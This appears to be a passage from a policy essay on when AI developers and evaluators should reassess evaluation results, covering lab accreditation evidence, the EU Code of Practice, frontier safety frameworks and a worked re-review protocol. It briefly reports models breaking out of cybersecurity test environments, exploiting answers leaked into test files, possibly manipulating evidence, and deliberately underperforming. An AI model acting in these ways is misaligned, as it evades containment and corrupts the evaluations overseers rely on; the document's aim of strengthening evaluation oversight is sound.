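Little direct evidence shows whether these rules make results more accurate. Most available studies compare accredited laboratories, which an outside body has assessed against a standard such as ISO/IEC 17025, with unaccredited ones. Accredited laboratories follow many rules besides those on suspect results, and well-run laboratories may be more likely to seek accreditation.

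Mathieson, Wood and colleagues (2008), in *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, studied a scheme in which food laboratories test the same materials. They picked 50 sets of results at random from the scheme's 2006 reports. Among ordinary results, accreditation made no detectable difference, but extreme results were about twice as common when the method wasn't accredited. Rules on suspect results would have roughly this effect if they worked, because they are designed to catch gross mistakes, not to make ordinary measurements more precise.

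The evidence from cancer testing is mixed. In *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality*, Tack, Schuuring and colleagues (2018) found that accredited laboratories made 47% fewer analysis errors in the first years of testing for changes in the NRAS gene. Over the longer period, accredited laboratories still made an estimated 38% fewer errors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the researchers' conclusion that the advantage disappeared is too strong. Accreditation was also associated with fewer errors in tests of the EGFR gene, but had no clear effect on errors in tests of two other genes. For one of those two, accredited laboratories more often failed to get a conclusive result. Tack and colleagues made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

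*External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing*, a study of genetic testing laboratories in Shanghai, offers more direct evidence about corrective action. Every laboratory that failed a round and then followed a standard correction procedure passed the later rounds. But few laboratories failed, and the study had no comparison group of failing laboratories that did nothing. Only three laboratories missed the top score in the first round, and all three were among the four newcomers, so they may have improved simply by gaining experience.

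The share of out-of-specification results that a drug company invalidates as laboratory errors appears to be a poor guide to its quality. FDA had proposed tracking this share, but ISPE's *Quality Metrics Pilot Program Wave 2* (2016), a study by a pharmaceutical engineering society, found no relationship between it and outside signs of quality, such as customer complaints. The study was fairly small, and the society had argued that FDA underestimated how much work the proposal would create for industry. But the result is plausible, because a company could have a low share either by making few laboratory errors or by not looking for them.

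Audits can have a similar weakness. *Impact of ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory accreditation in sub-Saharan Africa* measured one laboratory's progress by counting the faults that auditors recorded before and after accreditation. Such counts show how closely a laboratory follows the standard, but not whether its results are correct.

### What the rules take for granted

These rules work only if someone sets the specification before the result is known. *FDA Warning Letter* describes a company that found 17 tablet samples above the upper limit. Staff crossed out the limit in the batch record and wrote in a higher one instead of looking for the cause. FDA could object because the original limit came from an official standard. If the company had been free to set its own limit, it would not have broken a clear rule.

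The method must also be stable enough for the laboratory to know how much its readings normally vary. In Sten Westgard's survey, 46% of laboratories used the control manufacturer's ranges. If the manufacturer's standard deviation (SD) is twice the laboratory's own, a limit set at two of the manufacturer's SDs is four of the laboratory's. Two controls would then catch a shift of two of the laboratory's SDs in less than 5% of runs. Limits can also become outdated when the laboratory changes its instrument or procedure.

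Laboratories also need reference samples that behave in the test as real samples do. A hospital can buy control materials for a common blood test and use them to build a record over many runs. This is much harder for a laboratory measuring something new, or for AI evaluators whose models and tests change every few months.

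## Whether AI developers and evaluators should commit to reassessment in advance

AI evaluators may lack stable reference samples, but before a test they can still write down what would make them doubt it. By late 2026 some developers had promised to retest their models at set points, though few had promised to check whether the tests themselves were working. A rule that only required a new evaluation every three months would not catch the flaw in the benchmark with 20 impossible items, which would give the same wrong score of around 60% each time.

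### What the EU's Code requires

The most detailed commitments are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the EU's AI Act, which is a good reason to sign. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying rules.

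The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation "has been materially undermined".

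The Code gives five examples of such grounds. Four are about the model or the world: a listed condition is met, the model's abilities or behaviour change, people start using it differently, or there is a serious incident or near miss. The fifth is about the method, and covers developments that undermine the evaluations' external validity (how well they predict behaviour outside the test), greatly improve the available methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. If an outsider showed that a crucial grader had been rejecting correct answers, the developer might have to redo its assessment even though the model hadn't changed.

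This commits companies to reassessing the method, but only once somebody notices a problem. If a fault produces the reassuring score people expected, nobody has a reason to doubt it. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. A faulty test of an unchanged model could therefore go unexamined for as long as the model is on sale.

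The Code partly fills this gap with a yearly review of each company's safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. The review must consider whether the company's processes are still adequate, even if no one has complained. But it checks the general approach, so a company could complete it without reading any transcripts.

The duty to update also covers only faults that made a model look safer than it is, since those undermine the case for releasing it. A company doesn't have to act on a fault that made a harmless model look dangerous. Similarly, the Code instructs companies to give evaluators the engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that may have lowered a capability score, but has no matching instruction about faults that raised one. This is sensible when the concern is missing a danger, but it means that how closely a result is checked depends on what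 the result was. Anyone using the same scores to compare models should keep that in mind.

Companies must normally also use independent outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might turn these duties into a policy, including a section on updating model reports.

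### What developers have promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Four of the criteria bear directly on reassessment:

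| Commitment | Scores |
|---|---|
| How often to repeat evaluations | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%, seven of the 12 at 10% or below |
| Letting outsiders vet the evaluation methods | Nobody above 25% |
| Letting outsiders replicate the evaluations | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, nobody higher |
| Not interfering with outsiders' findings | All 12 at 0% |

The important contrast is between the first two rows. Naver, a South Korean company, made a very clear promise to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. No company promised as clearly to have someone else examine its methods.

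Many other commitments leave the decision to the company. Google DeepMind's framework allows for updates to its safety cases "if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. OpenAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards if it considered this necessary and if good enough testing was available.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic's score of 100% is also out of date, because Stelling and colleagues scored a policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

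Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy relies less on fixed tests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

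The policy does recommend that, once AI systems can automate research, developers carefully consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if its competitors don't.

An earlier revision, made in April 2026, may matter more in practice. It gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which provides some oversight from outside the board, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The company's managers can't prevent such a request by deciding that nothing looks wrong.

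After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also announced checks to be run whether or not anyone suspects a problem. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network settings before each evaluation and confirm that every challenge can be solved. Before the real runs start, testers should also let the model look for ways out of the test environment, under close supervision. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false. Anthropic says it follows these practices itself.

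These are rules for checking the method, and they would probably have prevented the incidents. But they deal with containment and impossible tasks, and don't cover when to reopen a result the company has already published. In September Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) notes that the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA have issued joint guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. The international network NAAIMES comes closer to a general rule on methods, with its advice to document a fault, decide what to re-run and record the changes. But this advice is not binding, and it applies only after someone has found the fault.

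The commitments to check evaluation methods are the Code's fifth ground for an update, its yearly framework review, and Anthropic's rules for setting up cybersecurity tests. Most of the others are promises to rerun evaluations.

### The case for deciding in advance

A written rule prevents developers and evaluators from choosing when to reassess. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos 5 shows why this might matter. It released the more usable version of the model, which was trained without some of the exercises in respecting limits. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic considered the difference to be within the variation it had seen between earlier runs.

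Attributing a small difference to chance was reasonable on the evidence. It was also convenient, and running more tests on both versions was an obvious way to check it. A rule written in advance could have required those tests after any decline in a safety score, however people felt about the model. The rule might not have changed the decision, because the tests didn't include the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 later behaved worst.

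Rules set in advance can also protect people who raise doubts. An employee who wants to reopen a result just before a release is, in effect, telling colleagues that they made a mistake and should miss their deadline. If the company has already agreed that certain test results require a review, the employee only has to point out that one of them has occurred.

The Code gives outside evaluators fairly strong protection. Companies that sign it may not retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow some basic rules. The companies also can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections go well beyond the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored at 0%.

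Employees get less protection. The Code's examples of a healthy culture include not punishing people who report risks to the authorities. It is unclear whether this would cover someone who took their doubts to an evaluator such as METR. One of the three researchers fired by OpenAI said the dispute was about contact with METR.

Rules set in advance can speed up corrections by settling what to publish first. In July, Anthropic published a diagnosis of its incidents along with the facts, and had to withdraw the diagnosis about six weeks later. Under the Code's rules on serious incidents, a company has five days after a serious cybersecurity breach to report what happened, who was affected and how the events unfolded, but it can leave the root cause analysis for a later report. If Anthropic had followed the same order, it could have disclosed the incidents just as fast without committing itself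 to an explanation.

Readers also have more reason to believe a clean result if they know which checks the developer had promised to run. Suppose 10% of evaluations have a serious fault. If a developer runs a check that would catch 80% of such faults and finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2%. With a check that would catch only 10% of them, the chance is still about 9%. A developer that chooses its checks after seeing the score can describe either one as "a thorough review that found no problems", and most readers couldn't tell the difference. Naming the check in advance lets other people judge how good it is before anyone has a reason to defend it, though it doesn't improve the check itself.

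In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument for binding commitments. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them. The Anthropic case fits this argument well, since existing methods were enough to check whether a machine could reach the internet.

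### The case against, and how far it goes

Anthropic has a fair reason to be reluctant to name its tests in advance, since nobody can write a rule for a fault they haven't imagined. Before its incidents, the company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A list of triggers written in 2025 would almost certainly have omitted such an exercise.

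A rule can catch faults that it doesn't name. Nobody on the OPERA team expected a loose cable to delay a signal by 73 nanoseconds, but a requirement to measure every delay once a year would have exposed the problem long before the team announced its result. Similarly, a rule to confirm that every task can be solved catches an expired target, a missing file or a badly worded instruction without anyone having to predict which. Random checks depend even less on foresight. So although unforeseen faults are a good reason not to rely on a list of specific causes, they are a weak argument against routine checks.

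Companies could also game the triggers. If a rule requires a new evaluation whenever training computation grows fourfold, a company can stop at 3.9 times. A less obvious example is in the Code, under which a developer need not use outside evaluators if its new model scores no higher than an older, accepted one on some lightweight benchmarks and meets a few other conditions. A grader that wrongly rejects the new model's answers would help it qualify, so the developer would have little reason to look for the fault.

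No wording will remove this problem completely. It helps to have some triggers that the developer doesn't control, such as the Trust's power to request a review of Anthropic's reports, or the AI Office's power to ask for more transcripts. A random draw is even harder to game, provided someone outside the team conducts it.

Checks also take time, and a developer that stops to do them may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic made a related argument when it dropped its earlier commitment to meet fixed safety standards whatever other companies did. It wrote that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That is a serious objection to an open-ended pause, but a much weaker one to a review that takes a few weeks, especially as the Code already treats 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. A promise to check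 every minor result would still waste money, so a good rule would depend on what is at stake.

The most serious objection to committing in advance is that people will follow the rule without doing the work. Anthropic used automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, and people decided what to do about each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. A rule requiring reviewers to investigate every flag would not have helped, because in a sense they had done that. Medical laboratories that repeat a control until it passes have the same problem.

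Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Recording a reason for every dismissal and having someone else re-examine a random sample of dismissals would also help. So would planting known faults among the flags. If reviewers dismiss three out of ten planted faults, they are probably dismissing a good share of the real ones too. These measures expose careless reviewing, though they don't make reviewers care about the answer.

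Fixed rules could also preserve outdated methods, because AI evaluation changes quickly. METR updated its time-horizon tasks twice in 2026, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July. Commitments to a particular benchmark or score would have become useless within months. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time in this field, but the Code avoids the worst of the problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations without naming any.

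A sensible commitment would fix how decisions are made and leave the tests free to change. For example, a company could have promised in 2023 that two people who don't know the score would review any result close to the threshold, and that rule would still make sense today. The company also needs a rule for changing its rules. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the plans in Anthropic's new safety roadmap as "fully subject to change", although the company says it will try not to make them less ambitious. At a minimum, a change should apply only to future evaluations, not to any whose result is already known.

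Legal penalties may also encourage vague commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, and breaches of precise promises are easier to catch. A company could accidentally break a promise to "review any score within ten points of the threshold" but would be unlikely to break one to "review results as appropriate." This is a reason for regulators or standards bodies to set a common minimum, so that a company doesn't take on extra legal risk by being specific.

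The case for committing in advance seems stronger than the case against, as long as companies commit to procedures and not to particular tests. Well-written rules could address most of the objections, but companies might still follow them only in form. Nobody has yet compared AI developers that follow such rules with developers that don't, so this judgement rests on how the mechanisms ought to work and on experience in other fields.

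### A protocol for a result just below the threshold

Suppose a company tests its models on 200 hacking tasks and adds strict safeguards to a model unless the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is below 60%. A new model solves 104 tasks, or 52%, with an interval of about 45% to 59%, so it avoids the safeguards. The company had forecast about 50%, so nobody is surprised, and everyone would like to release the model.

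Without a rule, that would probably be the end of it. But the company published the following rules before the test:

| Element | What the company promised | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Review any score within ten points of the threshold, above or below, and any specific fault that someone reports | The EU Code's safety margins and update duties |
| Preserved data | Save all transcripts, the grader and the test environment before anyone sees the score | Drug testing |
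| Blind reviewers | Hide the score, the model's name and the grader's marks | Physics experiments and the EU Code |
| Random checks | Review one in five of the results that set off no trigger | Audits of finished analyses |
| Stopping rule | Finish the listed checks, then accept the result | Limits on retesting drugs |
| Publication | Give the old and new figures and the reason for each change | The EU Code's log of changes |
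| Notice | Tell the regulator and everyone known to have relied on the old figure | The EU Code and testing laboratories |

The score of 52% is eight points below the threshold, so the review starts automatically. Until the review ends, the company treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold. This avoids a release that the company might have to reverse, but it also pressures the reviewers to finish quickly, which is one reason to set the list of checks beforehand.

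Reviewers need the saved data to re-mark the work. The Code requires companies to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. It doesn't clearly require them to keep every transcript that long, so the company's own promise goes further.

Two reviewers who have no stake in the release now mark 50 transcripts, chosen at random from the 200 and mixed with some from other models. They work separately, compare their marks, and try any task that looks impossible. Someone else then compares their marks with the grader's. Three or more grader errors among the 50 lead to a review of all 200. If only four of the 200 original marks were wrong, this would happen about 5% of the time, so a mostly sound test will rarely lead to a full review.

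The reviewers find nine errors, so they go on to the other 150 transcripts. In total they find that 12 of the failed tasks were impossible and that the grader had rejected 18 correct solutions. They also find eight passes in which the model had read the answer in a file left in the test environment. After removing the 12 impossible tasks and the eight with leaked answers, the company has 180 sound tasks, of which the model solved 114:

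(104 + 18 − 8) / (200 − 12 − 8) = 114 / 180 ≈ 63%

The new interval is about 56% to 70%, so the model no longer meets the condition for release without the safeguards, though its true rate may still be 60% or lower. The first interval had seemed to rule out a score above the threshold because it accounted only for chance, not for the 38 faulty results among the original 200.

Selective checking could have shifted the score in the direction the company or its critics wanted, even if every correction was valid. In a test of a dangerous ability, a pass is the unwelcome outcome, so a company hoping to release the model would probably look hardest at the 104 passes. It would have found and removed the eight with leaked answers and reported 96 out of 192, or 50%, which looks safer than the original result. A critic who examined only the failures would have reported 122 out of 188, or 65%.

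The company may now want another review, but the stopping rule allows one only if someone names a specific fault that the list didn't cover. The reviewers must then check both passes and failures for that fault. If nobody can name one, the result stays at 63%, even if people have a general feeling that the model can't be that capable.

The company publishes both figures, 52% and 63%, along with the number of tasks behind each correction. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale in September, when it added a note to its incident report listing two errors and their corrections. The report had said that a malicious software package stayed online for about 90 minutes, when it was actually less than an hour. Corrections like this are slightly embarrassing, but they let readers see the direction of the errors. If a company's corrections nearly always make its models look safer, readers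 have good reason to ask how it chooses what to check.

In this example, the only outsiders who may have relied on the 52% are a few early customers and an evaluator, so telling them is easy. If the model had already been on sale, the company would have had to give the AI Office its updated report within five business days of approving it. The Code doesn't require the company to message each customer directly, but the protocol does, because a hospital or bank that chose the model partly for its low hacking score may never read a revised report.

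If each transcript takes an hour to review, two reviewers need a little over six working days for the first 50 and nearly four more weeks for the rest. A second pair would halve the time for the rest, but more people would need access to sensitive material. Five weeks seems reasonable for a model that might help people break into computer systems, but not for a routine update to a weak model, for which the company could use a narrower band or a smaller sample.

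If the same faulty test had given another model 35%, the score would have been 25 points below the threshold and would not have triggered a review, so only the random draw could have led to one. With a one-in-five draw, a single faulty result has an 80% chance of going unreviewed. Across ten faulty results, though, the chance of reviewing at least one is 89%, and the company would then have to check the other nine for the same fault. Random checks are therefore more useful for discovering that a test is broken than for protecting against an error in any one model's result.

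The Code includes a smaller version of this check. Companies must include at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their reports to the AI Office. Five samples would include at least one faulty result about 65% of the time if 19% of the results were faulty, as in the example, but only about 23% of the time if 5% were. Officials would also have to recognise the fault, which may be difficult without the test environment.

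Re-marking transcripts can't show what the model would have done with a larger token budget, or whether it was deliberately holding back. The company could check the first by rerunning a random sample of the failed tasks with ten times as many tokens. For the second, it could try its elicitation methods on a password-locked model.
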